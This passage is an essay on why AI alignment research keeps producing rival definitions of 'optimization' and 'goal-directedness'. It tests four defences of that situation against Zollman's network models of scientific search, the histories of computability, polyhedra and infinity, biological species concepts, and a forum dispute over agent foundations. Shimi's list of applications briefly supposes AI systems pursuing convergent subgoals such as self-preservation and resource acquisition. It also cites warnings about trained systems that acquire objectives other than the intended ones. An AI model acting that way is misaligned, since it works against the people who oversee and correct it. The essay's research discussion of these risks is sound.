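The defence also needs some estimate of how long the early stage lasts, because otherwise nothing could count against it. Soares's version suggests that the stage is long, since he measured progress in generations of researchers.

### Parallel search

Rob Bensinger made the best-known statement of the second defence in a 2022 forum comment. A reader had asked whether to be encouraged or discouraged that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer concentrating on their own alignment research. Bensinger answered that it was discouraging, because the two felt that their past efforts had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. He thought a good way to find one was "for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different angles of attack". A large part of the field could then move to whichever approach had worked best. Nobody knows in advance which one that will be, so many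 people have to try approaches that are unlikely to succeed.

Bensinger preferred bets on research that would help a great deal in the most probable future if it succeeded, even if success was unlikely. He complained that nearly everyone working on the problem full-time was instead relying on unrealistically optimistic assumptions.

If people search for definitions in this way, we should see researchers give up their own definitions for others that work better. A fall in the number of competing definitions is weaker evidence, since it could also happen because people lost interest. If everyone is still using their own definition many years later, the field has tried many angles but has not made the expected shift to definitions that work better.

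Philosophers of science have studied this kind of search with computer models. Kevin Zollman published an influential one in 2010, using the history of peptic ulcers as his example. From the 1870s doctors had two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess acid, with some evidence for both. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show this bacterium well. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they are the main cause of ulcers. Zollman did not blame individual researchers for trusting a large and careful study, but as a group they had stopped looking too soon.

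His model works like this:

1. A group of scientists chooses between two methods. Each method has a fixed chance of success that nobody knows, and in the main simulations the two chances differ by only one in a thousand.
2. Each scientist has two numbers for each method, α and β, which work like tallies of past successes and failures. Her estimate of the method's chance of success is α/(α + β). The starting tallies are random numbers between 0 and 4.
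3. In every round, she picks the method she currently rates higher and tries it 1,000 times.
4. She adds the successes to α and the failures to β, counting her own trials and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
5. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

A scientist in this model can go wrong without making any error of reasoning. Suppose she works alone and starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for the first method, and α = 3 and β = 1 for the second. She therefore rates their chances of success at 0.25 and 0.75. The true chances are 0.8 and 0.75, so the first method is better. She tries the second 1,000 times, succeeds about 750 times, and now rates it at 753/1,004, which is still 0.75. She has no reason to switch, so she will almost certainly never learn that the first method is better.

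A whole group can get stuck in the same way if a run of misleading results reaches everybody early on. Zollman compared three networks of scientists. In the ring, each scientist hears only from two neighbours. The wheel adds one person at the centre who is in contact with everyone. In the complete network, everybody hears from everybody. Scientists in the ring found the better method most often, and those in the complete network found it least often. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people, and the denser ones did worse on average.

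Stubbornness can have the same effect as isolation. When Zollman let the starting tallies run as high as 7,000, so that 1,000 new trials hardly changed anyone's mind, the complete network did best. The ring did badly because its scientists, who were both stubborn and poorly informed, often had not agreed by the end. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", which *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* explains as exploring rival theories in parallel long enough to identify the best one and settle on it.

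Two later papers develop this idea. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends it to teams of all kinds, and argues that noisy communication, sparse contacts and habits such as inertia help a group by keeping more solutions under consideration until it agrees. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also considers how the same mechanisms do harm when a community is slow to agree on a theory that works.

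The claim that less contact helps has turned out to be fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings, mostly with Zollman's simpler model from 2007. In a group of ten choosing between methods with success rates of 50 and 51 per cent, the ring beat the complete network by less than two percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the better method's rate was 52.5 per cent or more. In a group of 100 with nearly equal methods, the ring always found the better one and the complete network did so 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

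Reduced contact helps only in small groups that collect little data and compare options of nearly equal quality. Elsewhere it slows everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues still found that transient diversity was necessary in all the models they discussed. They suggested better ways to get it, such as having scientists keep testing both options or requiring more data before a group rejects one.

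Conceptual alignment research might well meet these conditions, because it has few researchers, few clear tests and rival definitions that are hard to rank. But the Alignment Forum is closer to the complete network, since everyone can read everything, so any lasting diversity there has to come mainly from researchers' stubbornness or their taste for exploring. MIRI's policy of keeping research private limits sharing more than the ring does, since each scientist in the ring still passes every result to two others.

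A more basic mismatch is that every trial in the model is either a success or a failure, and everyone counts them the same way, so people eventually find out which method is better if enough of them keep trying it. But nobody can try a definition of "optimization" 1,000 times and count the successes. Until researchers agree on what would count as success, the model is no reason to expect a long search to end in agreement.

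### Can people divide conceptual work?

In the same 2022 essay, Soares gave a different reason to doubt that hundreds of people would help. He imagined that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding hundreds more would not speed them up.

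He called these two kinds of work parallelizable and serial. Observing how current systems behave is mostly parallelizable. Work that requires a theory of minds or optimization, or "just the right concepts for thinking about minds", is mostly serial. He was arguing against speeding up AI to gain some alignment progress. In his example, advanced AI is 26 years away, and losing two of those years is fatal even if people complete all 900 years of the parallelizable work in exchange. He said his real picture was more complicated, but he did think serial time was the bottleneck.

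In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues more generally that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results. A company that doubles everything it uses to make robots can make at least twice as many robots, but two teams that write the same paper have produced hardly more than one team would. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

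Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, also considers what happens when AI systems do the research. It becomes easy to have a million researchers, but copies of the same model currently share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. So hundreds of AI agents might not try hundreds of angles unless somebody made them think differently from one another.

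A commenter objected to Soares that people can prioritize serial work only if they already know which work to assign to whom, and that they may have to learn this from parallelizable research. The same commenter noted that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineering work is much easier to divide among people. The reply was that the examples came from theory because nobody yet knew how to align an advanced AI even in principle, and that engineers could help in large numbers once somebody had worked that out.

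The commenter's first point suggests a way to reconcile Soares and Bensinger. A short parallel search could show which lines of thought are worth starting, and a few people could then follow each one for a long time. If so, the length of each chain of definitions, in which later ones respond to earlier ones, matters more than the total number. Flint's definition, which comes with an answer to Filan, is one link in such a chain. A hundred definitions by people who had not read each other would widen the search, but on Soares's view they would hardly bring a clear concept closer.

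### Different purposes

In 2021 Adam Shimi described deconfusion in a way that allowed several definitions to last. In his doctoral thesis on distributed computing, he had mostly clarified how an existing formalism related to more familiar models instead of proposing new algorithms. Neither he nor his advisers quite knew what to do with this work, and he later decided that it had been deconfusion.

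Shimi described deconfusion as dissolving confusion about something by reducing it to better-understood ideas, with an application in mind. The application is the purpose for which someone wants the concept clarified, such as an alignment proposal that depends on it, or even plain curiosity. This purpose determines which clarification is good enough. Shimi was looking for the version of an intuition that helps with the task, not the essence of the concept. He compared this to writing a computer function that one doesn't yet know how to write. A programmer who wants it for fun will accept code that would be much too hard to maintain at work.

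He counted it as confusion when someone changes the meaning of a word between arguments without noticing, but not when a student struggles with a subject before studying a good textbook, because a clear account of it already exists.

Shimi distinguished three kinds of tool. A **handle** is the end product, such as a definition or formula, that makes a vague intuition precise enough to criticize. He imagined a space of concepts in which each point is a mathematical model together with an interpretation. An ideal handle picks out a single point, while a list of examples picks out every model that agrees with the examples, which may be enough for some purposes. Yudkowsky's score and Flint's basin of attraction are both handles in this sense.

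A **language** is a set of simpler concepts from which people can build handles. People need a language when they keep finding that some basic part is missing. Shimi's examples included Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, two mathematical frameworks from MIRI. He also included Hubinger and colleagues' paper, because it divided the alignment problem in a new way and gave partial handles for the pieces. He distinguished a handle from a language by asking whether people can use the result directly for their application or must first use it to clarify something else.

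A **translation** connects a confusing idea with a field that people understand better. It can be anything from a loose analogy to an isomorphism, an exact match between two structures. Shimi knew of no example in alignment. Flint's essay from the year before seems to be at least a partial example, since his optimizing systems resemble the attractors of dynamical systems theory.

These distinctions make some apparently rival definitions compatible. A language does not compete with a handle built from it, and two handles for different purposes do not compete with each other. If the defence is right, several definitions may survive permanently, but each will have a use its supporters can name. People should also stop applying a definition outside its use, and drop it if that use disappears.

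Shimi tried out the method on goal-directedness in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021). He had earlier argued against working backwards from the arguments about AI risk that use the concept. He now admitted that this had been a mistake, which had led him into tangents with no means of checking whether they were relevant. He listed four applications:

- Many arguments about AI risk rely on convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any final goal. Goal-directedness should be necessary for having them, though it need not be sufficient.
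- Researchers often assume that an AI system with a goal acts optimally. Even AlphaGo does not strictly do so, so the concept should cover systems that are merely competent. But it should not cover everything.
- Hubinger and colleagues' warnings about trained networks depend on internal search for an explicit objective, which Shimi thought was too narrow. Goal-directedness should be sufficient for their warnings to apply.
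- Some researchers think a system that seeks its overseer's approval is less goal-directed than one that simply maximizes a quantity. The concept should agree with them.

Shimi still hoped that one concept would meet all four demands. The first demand means that every system that could have convergent subgoals is goal-directed, and the third means that Hubinger and colleagues' warnings apply to every goal-directed system. These two demands are compatible only if the warnings apply to every system that could have convergent subgoals.

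A planning program written by hand, with exactly the objective its programmer intended, might well acquire resources, which would put it in C. But it is not in R, because the warnings are about training that produces a different objective from the intended one. If so, no single definition can satisfy both demands unless it applies only to trained systems, as Shimi may have had in mind.

The different-purposes defence therefore goes further than Shimi did. His account allows definitions to remain separate, but he was looking for a single definition. When a reader asked what deconfusion would finally produce, he answered that it depended on the application, but that in principle he had in mind a full mathematical formalization with just the right amount of freedom, something like a theory in physics.

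He also believed that an application makes deconfusion easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. That is true if the application is a task at which a definition can fail, but much less true if the application is satisfying curiosity, which almost any definition can do. He did hold his own account of deconfusion to the stricter standard, saying that it had not yet been useful enough for him to call it a definition.

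### Informative failure

The remaining defence is that people can learn from a definition even if it is wrong. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. He took the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. Shimura tried to imitate him and found that good mistakes were hard to make.

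Shimi applied this to colleagues' work. He wondered whether Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking left out how power is used, and whether the goals they covered resembled those that real systems would have. But stating the theorems had made such gaps easier to notice. The Alignment Research Center had posed the problem of getting AI systems to report what they know. Shimi disagreed with the problem's constraints and with every proposed solution, but thought it had prompted people to try to solve it or explain why they couldn't.

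He expected researchers to correct and refine many ideas, and often to discard them "except for a small bit". If this holds for definitions, there should be a written record of refutations, and researchers should retire refuted definitions and be able to say which small bit they kept. Filan's bottle cap is a good example of a recorded refutation, since later writers took care to exclude it, but a poor example of retirement, because researchers still discuss Yudkowsky's bare score.

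Readers of the essay, which Shimi wrote at the alignment start-up Conjecture, raised some good objections. One agreed that great ideas have often looked like garbage at first, but pointed out that plenty of garbage must have looked like garbage too. He asked whether the good ideas had any qualities that people could have recognized at the time. Without an answer, a list of famous successes cannot help anyone decide which odd definition deserves more work. He also noted that past ideas that failed at one problem could still succeed by solving another, whereas alignment researchers need to solve this one.

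Another reader thought a few people should try to prove that the problem has no solution. Mathematicians had hoped for a system that was both consistent and complete until Gödel proved that they could not have one for arithmetic. Shimi was open to arguments of this kind, which could be especially useful for definitions. A proof that no definition of "goal-directedness" can meet every demand people make on it would show them which demands to give up and let them stop searching for one that meets them all.

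The essay also contains some of the parallel-search defence. Shimi disliked being asked which alignment researcher he would want ten copies of, because people usually learn less and less from the same angle. He wanted a more varied group. A reader replied that variety should come from many people thinking carefully, and that aiming for it directly could produce many wacky approaches.

### Where the predictions conflict

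Imagine that a word has five competing definitions today. The table shows how each defence fits five possible futures.

| What happens to the five definitions | Early stage | Parallel search | Different purposes | Informative failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refined version replaces them all, and people record what was wrong with each | Fits | Fits, if people moved because it worked better | Fits only if every use needs the same thing | Fits |
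| All five last for decades, each with its own use | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | No prediction, if nobody has refuted them |
| Everyone adopts the first plausible one within months | Fits only if it improves on the others | Conflicts, because the search was too short | Conflicts, if the uses differ | Conflicts, if nobody tested the others |
| Someone refutes all five and explains why, but has no replacement | Conflicts, unless a better one follows | Conflicts, because there is nothing to move to | Conflicts, if the uses remain | Fits |
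| Ten more appear, with no links, no uses and no refutations | Conflicts | Conflicts, unless the search has just begun | Conflicts | Conflicts |

Someone who says only that many definitions are normal can claim any of the first four futures as a success, and even in the last one can say that it is still early. Each defence on its own rules out much more than that general claim does.

The defences also lead to conflicting advice for researchers and funders. Under the early-stage defence, a definition still in use alongside its rivals after decades is unfinished, whereas under the different-purposes defence it may be finished. Zollman's stubborn scientists help their group by continuing with a method after bad results, but a researcher who wants to learn from failure should drop a refuted definition. A funder who accepts Bensinger's argument has reason to pay many people to try different things,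 while one who accepts Soares's would rather support a few people for decades and would worry if they kept starting again.

People could combine the defences, for example by searching in parallel for the best definition for each purpose and keeping only the winners. But they would then have to say what the purposes are and how a definition can lose. For "optimization", a defender who appeals to different purposes should be able to name one use for Yudkowsky's score and another for the search definition, and should object when someone treats evidence about one definition as evidence about the other. A defender who appeals to the early stage should instead be able to say which later definition has made Yudkowsky's score unnecessary.

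## Have rival definitions led to clear concepts in mathematics and science?

All four defences rely on history. If people normally reach a clear concept through many rough definitions, history should contain examples. There are at least two good ones, one about calculation and one about solid shapes. But biologists have worked for a long time with many definitions of "species" and "life" without settling on a single definition of either.

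### Computability

Before anyone built an electronic computer, mathematicians talked about "effective" or "mechanical" methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if a person can follow it with pencil and paper, using a finite list of exact instructions, and reach the result in a finite number of steps without insight. Long multiplication is an effective method. This informal description was enough when people only had to recognize an effective method when they saw one.

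In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described what they called the main problem of mathematical logic, which was to find an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", is provable. Hilbert expected that such a method existed, and anyone who found one could have shown it to him without defining "effective method". Proving that no such method exists requires an exact definition, because the proof must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

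An early candidate, the primitive recursive functions, had already failed. Thoralf Skolem introduced them in 1923. They are built up from very simple functions by repetition, as multiplication is from addition. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can work out by rote but that grows too fast to be built this way. This one counterexample was enough because nobody doubted that a person could calculate it.

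There were better candidates by the mid-1930s. Kurt Gödel had done the most to develop a wider class, now called the recursive functions. Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene worked with λ-definable functions, whose values come from repeated substitution, and proved that the two classes are identical. In 1936 Church proposed to define "effectively calculable" as membership of this class. In the same year Alan Turing independently proposed a definition based on an imaginary machine that moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. Turing heard of Church's proposal while preparing his paper and quickly proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Both men showed that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

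Gödel rejected Church's proposal to define calculable functions as the λ-definable ones, regarding it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935. Gödel had suggested stating the generally accepted properties of calculation as axioms and seeing what followed from them. Church's definition was not based on such axioms. A reader can check that λ-definable functions are calculable, but the definition doesn't show why every calculation should be reducible to repeated substitution. The match with Gödel's own recursive functions does not seem to have persuaded him either.

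Turing started from the people who did calculations for a living, whom everyone then called "computers":

1. A computer writes symbols in squares on paper and can tell only a finite number of different symbols apart.
2. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and can move her attention only a limited distance at a time.
3. What she does next depends only on the symbols she is looking at and her state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind matter.
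4. Her work breaks down into steps so simple that each changes at most one symbol.
5. A machine with a tape and a finite number of internal states can imitate every such step.

If this account of calculating by rote is correct, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person can. Anyone who doubts the definition can therefore look for a mistake in the list. Gödel called Turing's analysis "correct … beyond any doubt", and Church conceded that it made the link with the ordinary idea of a method immediately evident. Decades later, Gödel questioned the third step because he thought that a mind keeps developing and that the number of its states might not stay finite.

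Agreement among the definitions of computability was weaker evidence than it looks. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what would rule out a systematic error, since if one of the equivalent definitions is wrong, they all are. Emil Post complained that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". The many proofs of equivalence show that the idea does not depend on anyone's choice of notation. But Gödel changed his mind because of an argument from the ordinary idea of computability to one particular definition.

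The definitions of Church, Gödel and Turing also looked very different, but they turned out to agree on which functions are computable. The only real competitor was primitive recursion, which Ackermann ruled out with a computable function that is not primitive recursive. Definitions of "optimization" disagree about particular cases. Hubinger and colleagues' search definition excludes a thermostat, while Flint's definition counts the thermostat and its room together as an optimizing system, so the two can't be proved equivalent unless one of them is changed.

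Gödel thought that computability was unusual, even within mathematical logic. In 1946 he said that it was the first interesting concept about knowledge to receive an absolute definition, one that did not depend on the formal system chosen. Logicians had defined other important concepts, such as provability and definability, only relative to a given language.

### Polyhedra

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) told the later history of this formula as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, to argue that mathematics grows as people keep using criticism to improve their guesses.

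A footnote by Lakatos shows how much can depend on having the right concept. In about 1639 René Descartes wrote down that the number of angles on all the faces of a polyhedron is 2F + 2V − 4, and that it is also twice the number of edges. A cube has 24 such angles, which is 12 + 16 − 4 and also 2 × 12. Equating the two expressions gives Euler's formula in one line. Descartes did not do this because, Lakatos argues, he was still thinking in terms of angles and faces. Euler had to invent a word for the edge of a solid. Introducing that concept was a clear case of deconfusion, and it involved no rival definitions.

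They came later, when people tried to prove the formula. The teacher in the dialogue presents a proof from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, in which the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat leaves V and E unchanged and lowers F by one. Drawing diagonals until every region is a triangle doesn't change V − E + F, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The triangles are then removed one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

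The pupils respond with shapes for which the formula fails. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) goes through these shapes one at a time, along with the changes the formula's defenders make to their definitions. A tetrahedron is a pyramid with four triangular faces, and Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid with twelve star-shaped faces that pass through one another.

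| Shape | V − E + F | What the defenders then require |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface and not a solid, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge |
| Two tetrahedra joined at a corner | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | There is a route from any face to any other that does not pass through a corner |
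| Kepler's urchin | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The sides of a face meet only at its corners |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point in space, some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |

Each new requirement removes the latest counterexample but does little to explain why the formula works for the remaining shapes. The dialogue includes the absurd end point of this series, which is to define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. That definition makes counterexamples impossible but doesn't help anyone learn which shapes satisfy the formula.

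Other words, such as "face", caused some of the trouble. A person who sees the urchin as 60 triangles, with 32 corners and 90 edges, gets 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, so whether it is a counterexample depends on what counts as a face. The same is true of the picture frame, whose front consists of four pieces that meet at the mitred corners. If someone instead counts the front and back as one ring-shaped face each, the sum is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 and the counterexample seems to vanish. To keep it, people have to agree that a face cannot have a hole in it.

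The pupils learn more when they ask which step of the proof fails for a given shape. The picture frame and the hollow cube won't stretch flat even after a face is removed, so the formula's defenders can state the theorem for shapes that do, without deciding what deserves the name "polyhedron". The ordinary cube also exposes a careless step in the proof, even though the formula holds for it. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened network takes away one face but no edges, which changes the total. The pupils can repair the proof by removing the triangles from the outside in the right order.

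The condition that emerged was useful. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) explains that the formula singles out the polyhedra that are equivalent to a sphere, meaning they can be deformed into one without tearing or gluing. The picture frame deforms into a ring instead. In modern topology, each hole through a surface lowers the total by two, so zero is the correct total for the frame, which has one hole. The shapes first listed as exceptions led to a way to classify surfaces.

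Yet "polyhedron" itself still has several definitions. The Math Doctors' *What is a Polyhedron … Really?* says you have to decide whether a box with a smaller box inside it is a polyhedron. The university lecture notes *MATH 348 lecture 31* mention that people define the word in slightly different ways, and then exclude a cube with a square hole drilled through it. Mathematicians stopped being confused without ever agreeing on one definition, and the differences do no harm because anyone can work out which theorems hold under which definition.

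Polyhedra are better evidence for the defence than computability, because the definitions of a polyhedron conflicted and people learned from the failures. But Lakatos called his dialogue "distilled" history and put the real history in the footnotes. The tidy order in which each counterexample leads to the next definition is partly his own work.

The pupils also had a formula and a proof, which writers on optimization lack, so they could use a counterexample to find a faulty step. Filan's bottle cap shows that a definition admits something it shouldn't, but the definition has no proof to check for the mistake. People can only adjust the definition and wait for the next counterexample, much as the defenders in the dialogue did.

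### Infinity and electromagnetism

In his 2018 update, Nate Soares explained deconfusion with two other historical examples: infinity before Georg Cantor and electromagnetism before Maxwell. He mentioned no rival definitions in either, but there were two rival ways of comparing sizes in the case of infinity.

Two ideas about size conflict when applied to infinite collections. One is that a whole is always larger than any of its parts. The other is that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. For finite collections the two always agree. But Galileo observed in 1638 that every whole number pairs with its square, although the squares are only some of the whole numbers. He concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. In a book on the paradoxes of infinity, published in 1851, Bernard Bolzano accepted the pairing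 but denied that it made the collections equal in size. Later in the century, Cantor defined equal size by pairing and built a theory on that definition.

That theory answers the questions Soares had asked as a ten-year-old. Eight plus infinity is still infinity because you can put eight new objects at the front of an endless list and move everything else down eight places. Subtracting infinity from both sides goes wrong because the answer depends on what you take away. If you start with the positive whole numbers and remove every number above eight, eight are left, but if you remove the even numbers, infinitely many are left.

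Cantor's success left more than one concept of infinite number. He distinguished the size of a collection from the order of its members. Adding eight objects to an endless list leaves its size the same, but changes its order if they go at the end rather than the beginning. In 2003 Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso also published a consistent theory of sizes that preserves the principle that a whole is larger than its part. This history fits the different-purposes defence rather well. Pairing became standard because it was so useful, and mathematicians can say exactly how the alternatives differ from it.

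Electromagnetism was a different kind of dispute because the rivals were theories about the world, which experiments could test. Faraday thought in terms of lines of force that fill space, while others, such as Wilhelm Weber, explained the same effects by forces that act directly between distant charges. Heinrich Hertz's detection of electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s was strong evidence for Maxwell's field theory. No similar measurement could settle the meaning of "optimization".

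Nate Soares also made the distillation sound quicker than it was. He says Maxwell expressed Faraday's hundreds of pages in three lines, but Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations. The compact form in today's textbooks is largely the work of Oliver Heaviside, about twenty years later. Another of Soares's examples took far longer. Archimedes reached useful results in calculus some two thousand years before anyone turned it into a teachable method. Both cases support his claim that private intuitions can become shared knowledge, but they give no reason to think that rival definitions speed this up.

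### Species and life

Biology has had much longer than AI alignment to settle its basic terms. In 2006 the philosopher John Wilkins published a list of 26 species concepts. The most familiar, promoted by Ernst Mayr, defines a species as a group of populations that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. It doesn't work for bacteria that reproduce without sex, and nobody can test it on fossils. A phylogenetic concept defines a species as roughly the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can reliably tell apart from others. An ecological concept defines a species by the way of life its populations are adapted to. These definitions compete, because two populations can be one species under Mayr's concept and two under a phylogenetic one.

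Evolutionary biology plainly flourished despite its competing definitions of species. Specialists can often say which concept they are using, and a bacteriologist loses little by using a different one from an ornithologist. Kevin de Queiroz argued in 2007 that the disagreement was also shallower than it looked, because nearly all the concepts describe separately evolving lineages and biologists disagree mainly about which evidence shows that two lineages have separated. If he is right, his account connects many of the definitions without requiring anyone to give theirs up.

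But having several definitions can cause problems for people who have to combine results from different specialists. Biologists who use a phylogenetic concept tend to count more species among the same organisms, because they split some groups that Mayr's concept would leave whole. Each of the resulting species then has a smaller population and often a smaller range. A conservation agency could therefore see its count of endangered species rise even if no animals had died. The problem is worst for people who don't know which definition a figure is based on.

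Life is a harder case, because it isn't clear that biologists need a definition. In 2012 the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that defining life is either impossible or pointless. He thought that attempts to define the everyday concept would fail, because psychological evidence suggests that it has no strict definition. If the aim is instead a scientific concept, each discipline can define life for its own purposes, but evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and artificial life researchers study different things, and Machery saw no point in making them agree.

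Most biologists can do their work without deciding whether a virus is alive. A definition ought to matter most in the search for life on other planets. Since the 1990s, NASA has used a working definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. But evolution is too slow for a lander to detect, so engineers have to choose more immediate signs. When the Viking landers tested Martian soil in 1976, one experiment gave the result its designers had expected from living things, but another instrument found no clear trace of organic molecules. Scientists then argued mostly about the soil's chemistry, and a better definition of life would not have settled the argument.

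Machery's argument is a bigger problem for someone who defends competing definitions of "goal-directedness" as steps towards a single one than for someone who says that different purposes need different definitions. But biologists studying species and life could rely on observation and experiment without an agreed definition. They can breed birds and sequence their genes whatever they think a species is. If conceptual research on alignment is supposed to come before the observations and guide them, an unsettled definition could do more harm in alignment than it did in biology.

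### The dispute over Altair's essay

Alex Altair compared agent foundations with computability in August 2025. In *Agent foundations*, he describes spending his working day reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and never thinking that he needs an experiment. He compares being asked for one to being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test. In his view, current AI models do not display what he is trying to understand. He thinks the answers are already contained in what people know, as the truth of a conjecture is contained in the axioms.

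Altair doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, because Archimedes had no experience of computing machines to direct his attention to the right ideas. But Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time, in the nineteenth century, could have discovered it without first inventing the transistor, if they had thought the world depended on it. He thinks today's researchers have enough experience of agents to be in a similar position.

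The most popular reply to the essay, by an anonymous outsider to AI safety, argued that the point of experiments is to find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. For every model that captures a complicated system, the critic wrote, vastly more look similar but do not. The critic also argued that there is a selection effect, because people hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and not about what was "left in the dustbin of history". Computation may have been a one-off, an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat formal version. The critic added that humans and current AI models are agents we can already study, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that could not be tested on either.

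The objection about selection applies to nearly everything in the first half of this history. Turing and Euler are famous because their concepts worked out, so anyone looking for cases where rival definitions led to clarity will find them, even if such cases are rare.

The commenter aysja answered with a list of foundational ideas that began in philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory and Turing machines. The commenter agreed that there is a selection effect, but said that most experiments are discarded too. Even if such thinking rarely succeeds, its expected value can still be high if the few successes account for a large share of scientific progress.

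The critic answered that most of those ideas survived because scientists later checked them against experiments and repaired or discarded the mistaken versions. This is a strong reply about relativity but a weak one about Turing's definition, which was tested against calculations that everybody already accepted, not against laboratory results. But the critic was right that a failed experiment usually gives people a reason to drop a theory, whereas a definition that nobody uses can stay on the website.

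Altair replied that he had not used "experiments" to mean every kind of contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and intends to work out concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. He did not have such a theory after more than three years, and would not be surprised if it took a few more. He told another commenter, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a better position than the one in the essay, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that current models do not display the phenomenon.

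Cole Wyeth gave an example of the kind of test the critics wanted. Based on Solomonoff induction, the perfect but uncomputable method of prediction, he expected language models to do fairly well, without special training, at predicting the sequences that method is designed for, and apparently they do. He called the connection very loose, and the result is evidence about a theory of learning more than about any definition of an agent. Still, it shows that people can sometimes check ideas of this sort against existing systems.

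Altair had written that Turing worked on the nature of computation so that people could build better computers. Two other commenters pointed out that in 1936 Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's decision problem, and that his practical work on machines came later. Altair said he had not been very confident and welcomed the correction. It weakens the analogy more than that exchange suggests. Turing started with a precise question that somebody else had posed, and anyone could see whether his definition answered it, while Altair has the broad aim of making AI safer and is still looking for the precise question.

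The critic also quoted an older exchange in which a reader called Villiam imagined two groups who wanted to know how planets move. Group A assumes that there is a simple mathematical rule and guesses that the orbits are circles. Group B replies that nature is too complicated for simple rules. Group A is wrong about circles, but its successors are the ones who find the answer, because group B has nothing to work on next.

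Richard Ngo agreed about planets but thought they were a special case, because planetary motion is relatively easy to formalize and astronomers could only observe it. He asked Villiam to imagine the same conversation among sociologists who study what makes people happy, or investors who want to know which start-ups will succeed. In those fields, group B can make progress by trial and error, as biologists and inventors do, while group A may spend years on elegant equations that rely on unjustified simplifications. Ngo's 2018 phrase "realism about rationality" reflected this concern. He suspected that people were treating intelligence like physics without having shown that the two subjects were alike.

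Ngo later wrote in a comment on Altair's essay that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he used to criticize, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't explain in the comment what persuaded him. The contrast is still useful, whichever side is right about intelligence. Group A and group B can each cite many past successes, but neither can prove before the work is done that its examples are the relevant ones.

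### Why history gives no base rate

In both successes, people could tell when a definition had failed without first agreeing on the definition. Everyone accepted that a person could work out Ackermann's function, and everyone could count the corners of a picture frame. People also needed the definitions for a particular job. Logicians needed to know whether Hilbert's method existed, and geometers wanted to know when Euler's formula held. A definition that helped with the job had an indisputable advantage over its rivals. Eventually somebody supplied a proof or an argument that explained why the definition worked, and Gödel was not satisfied until he had one.

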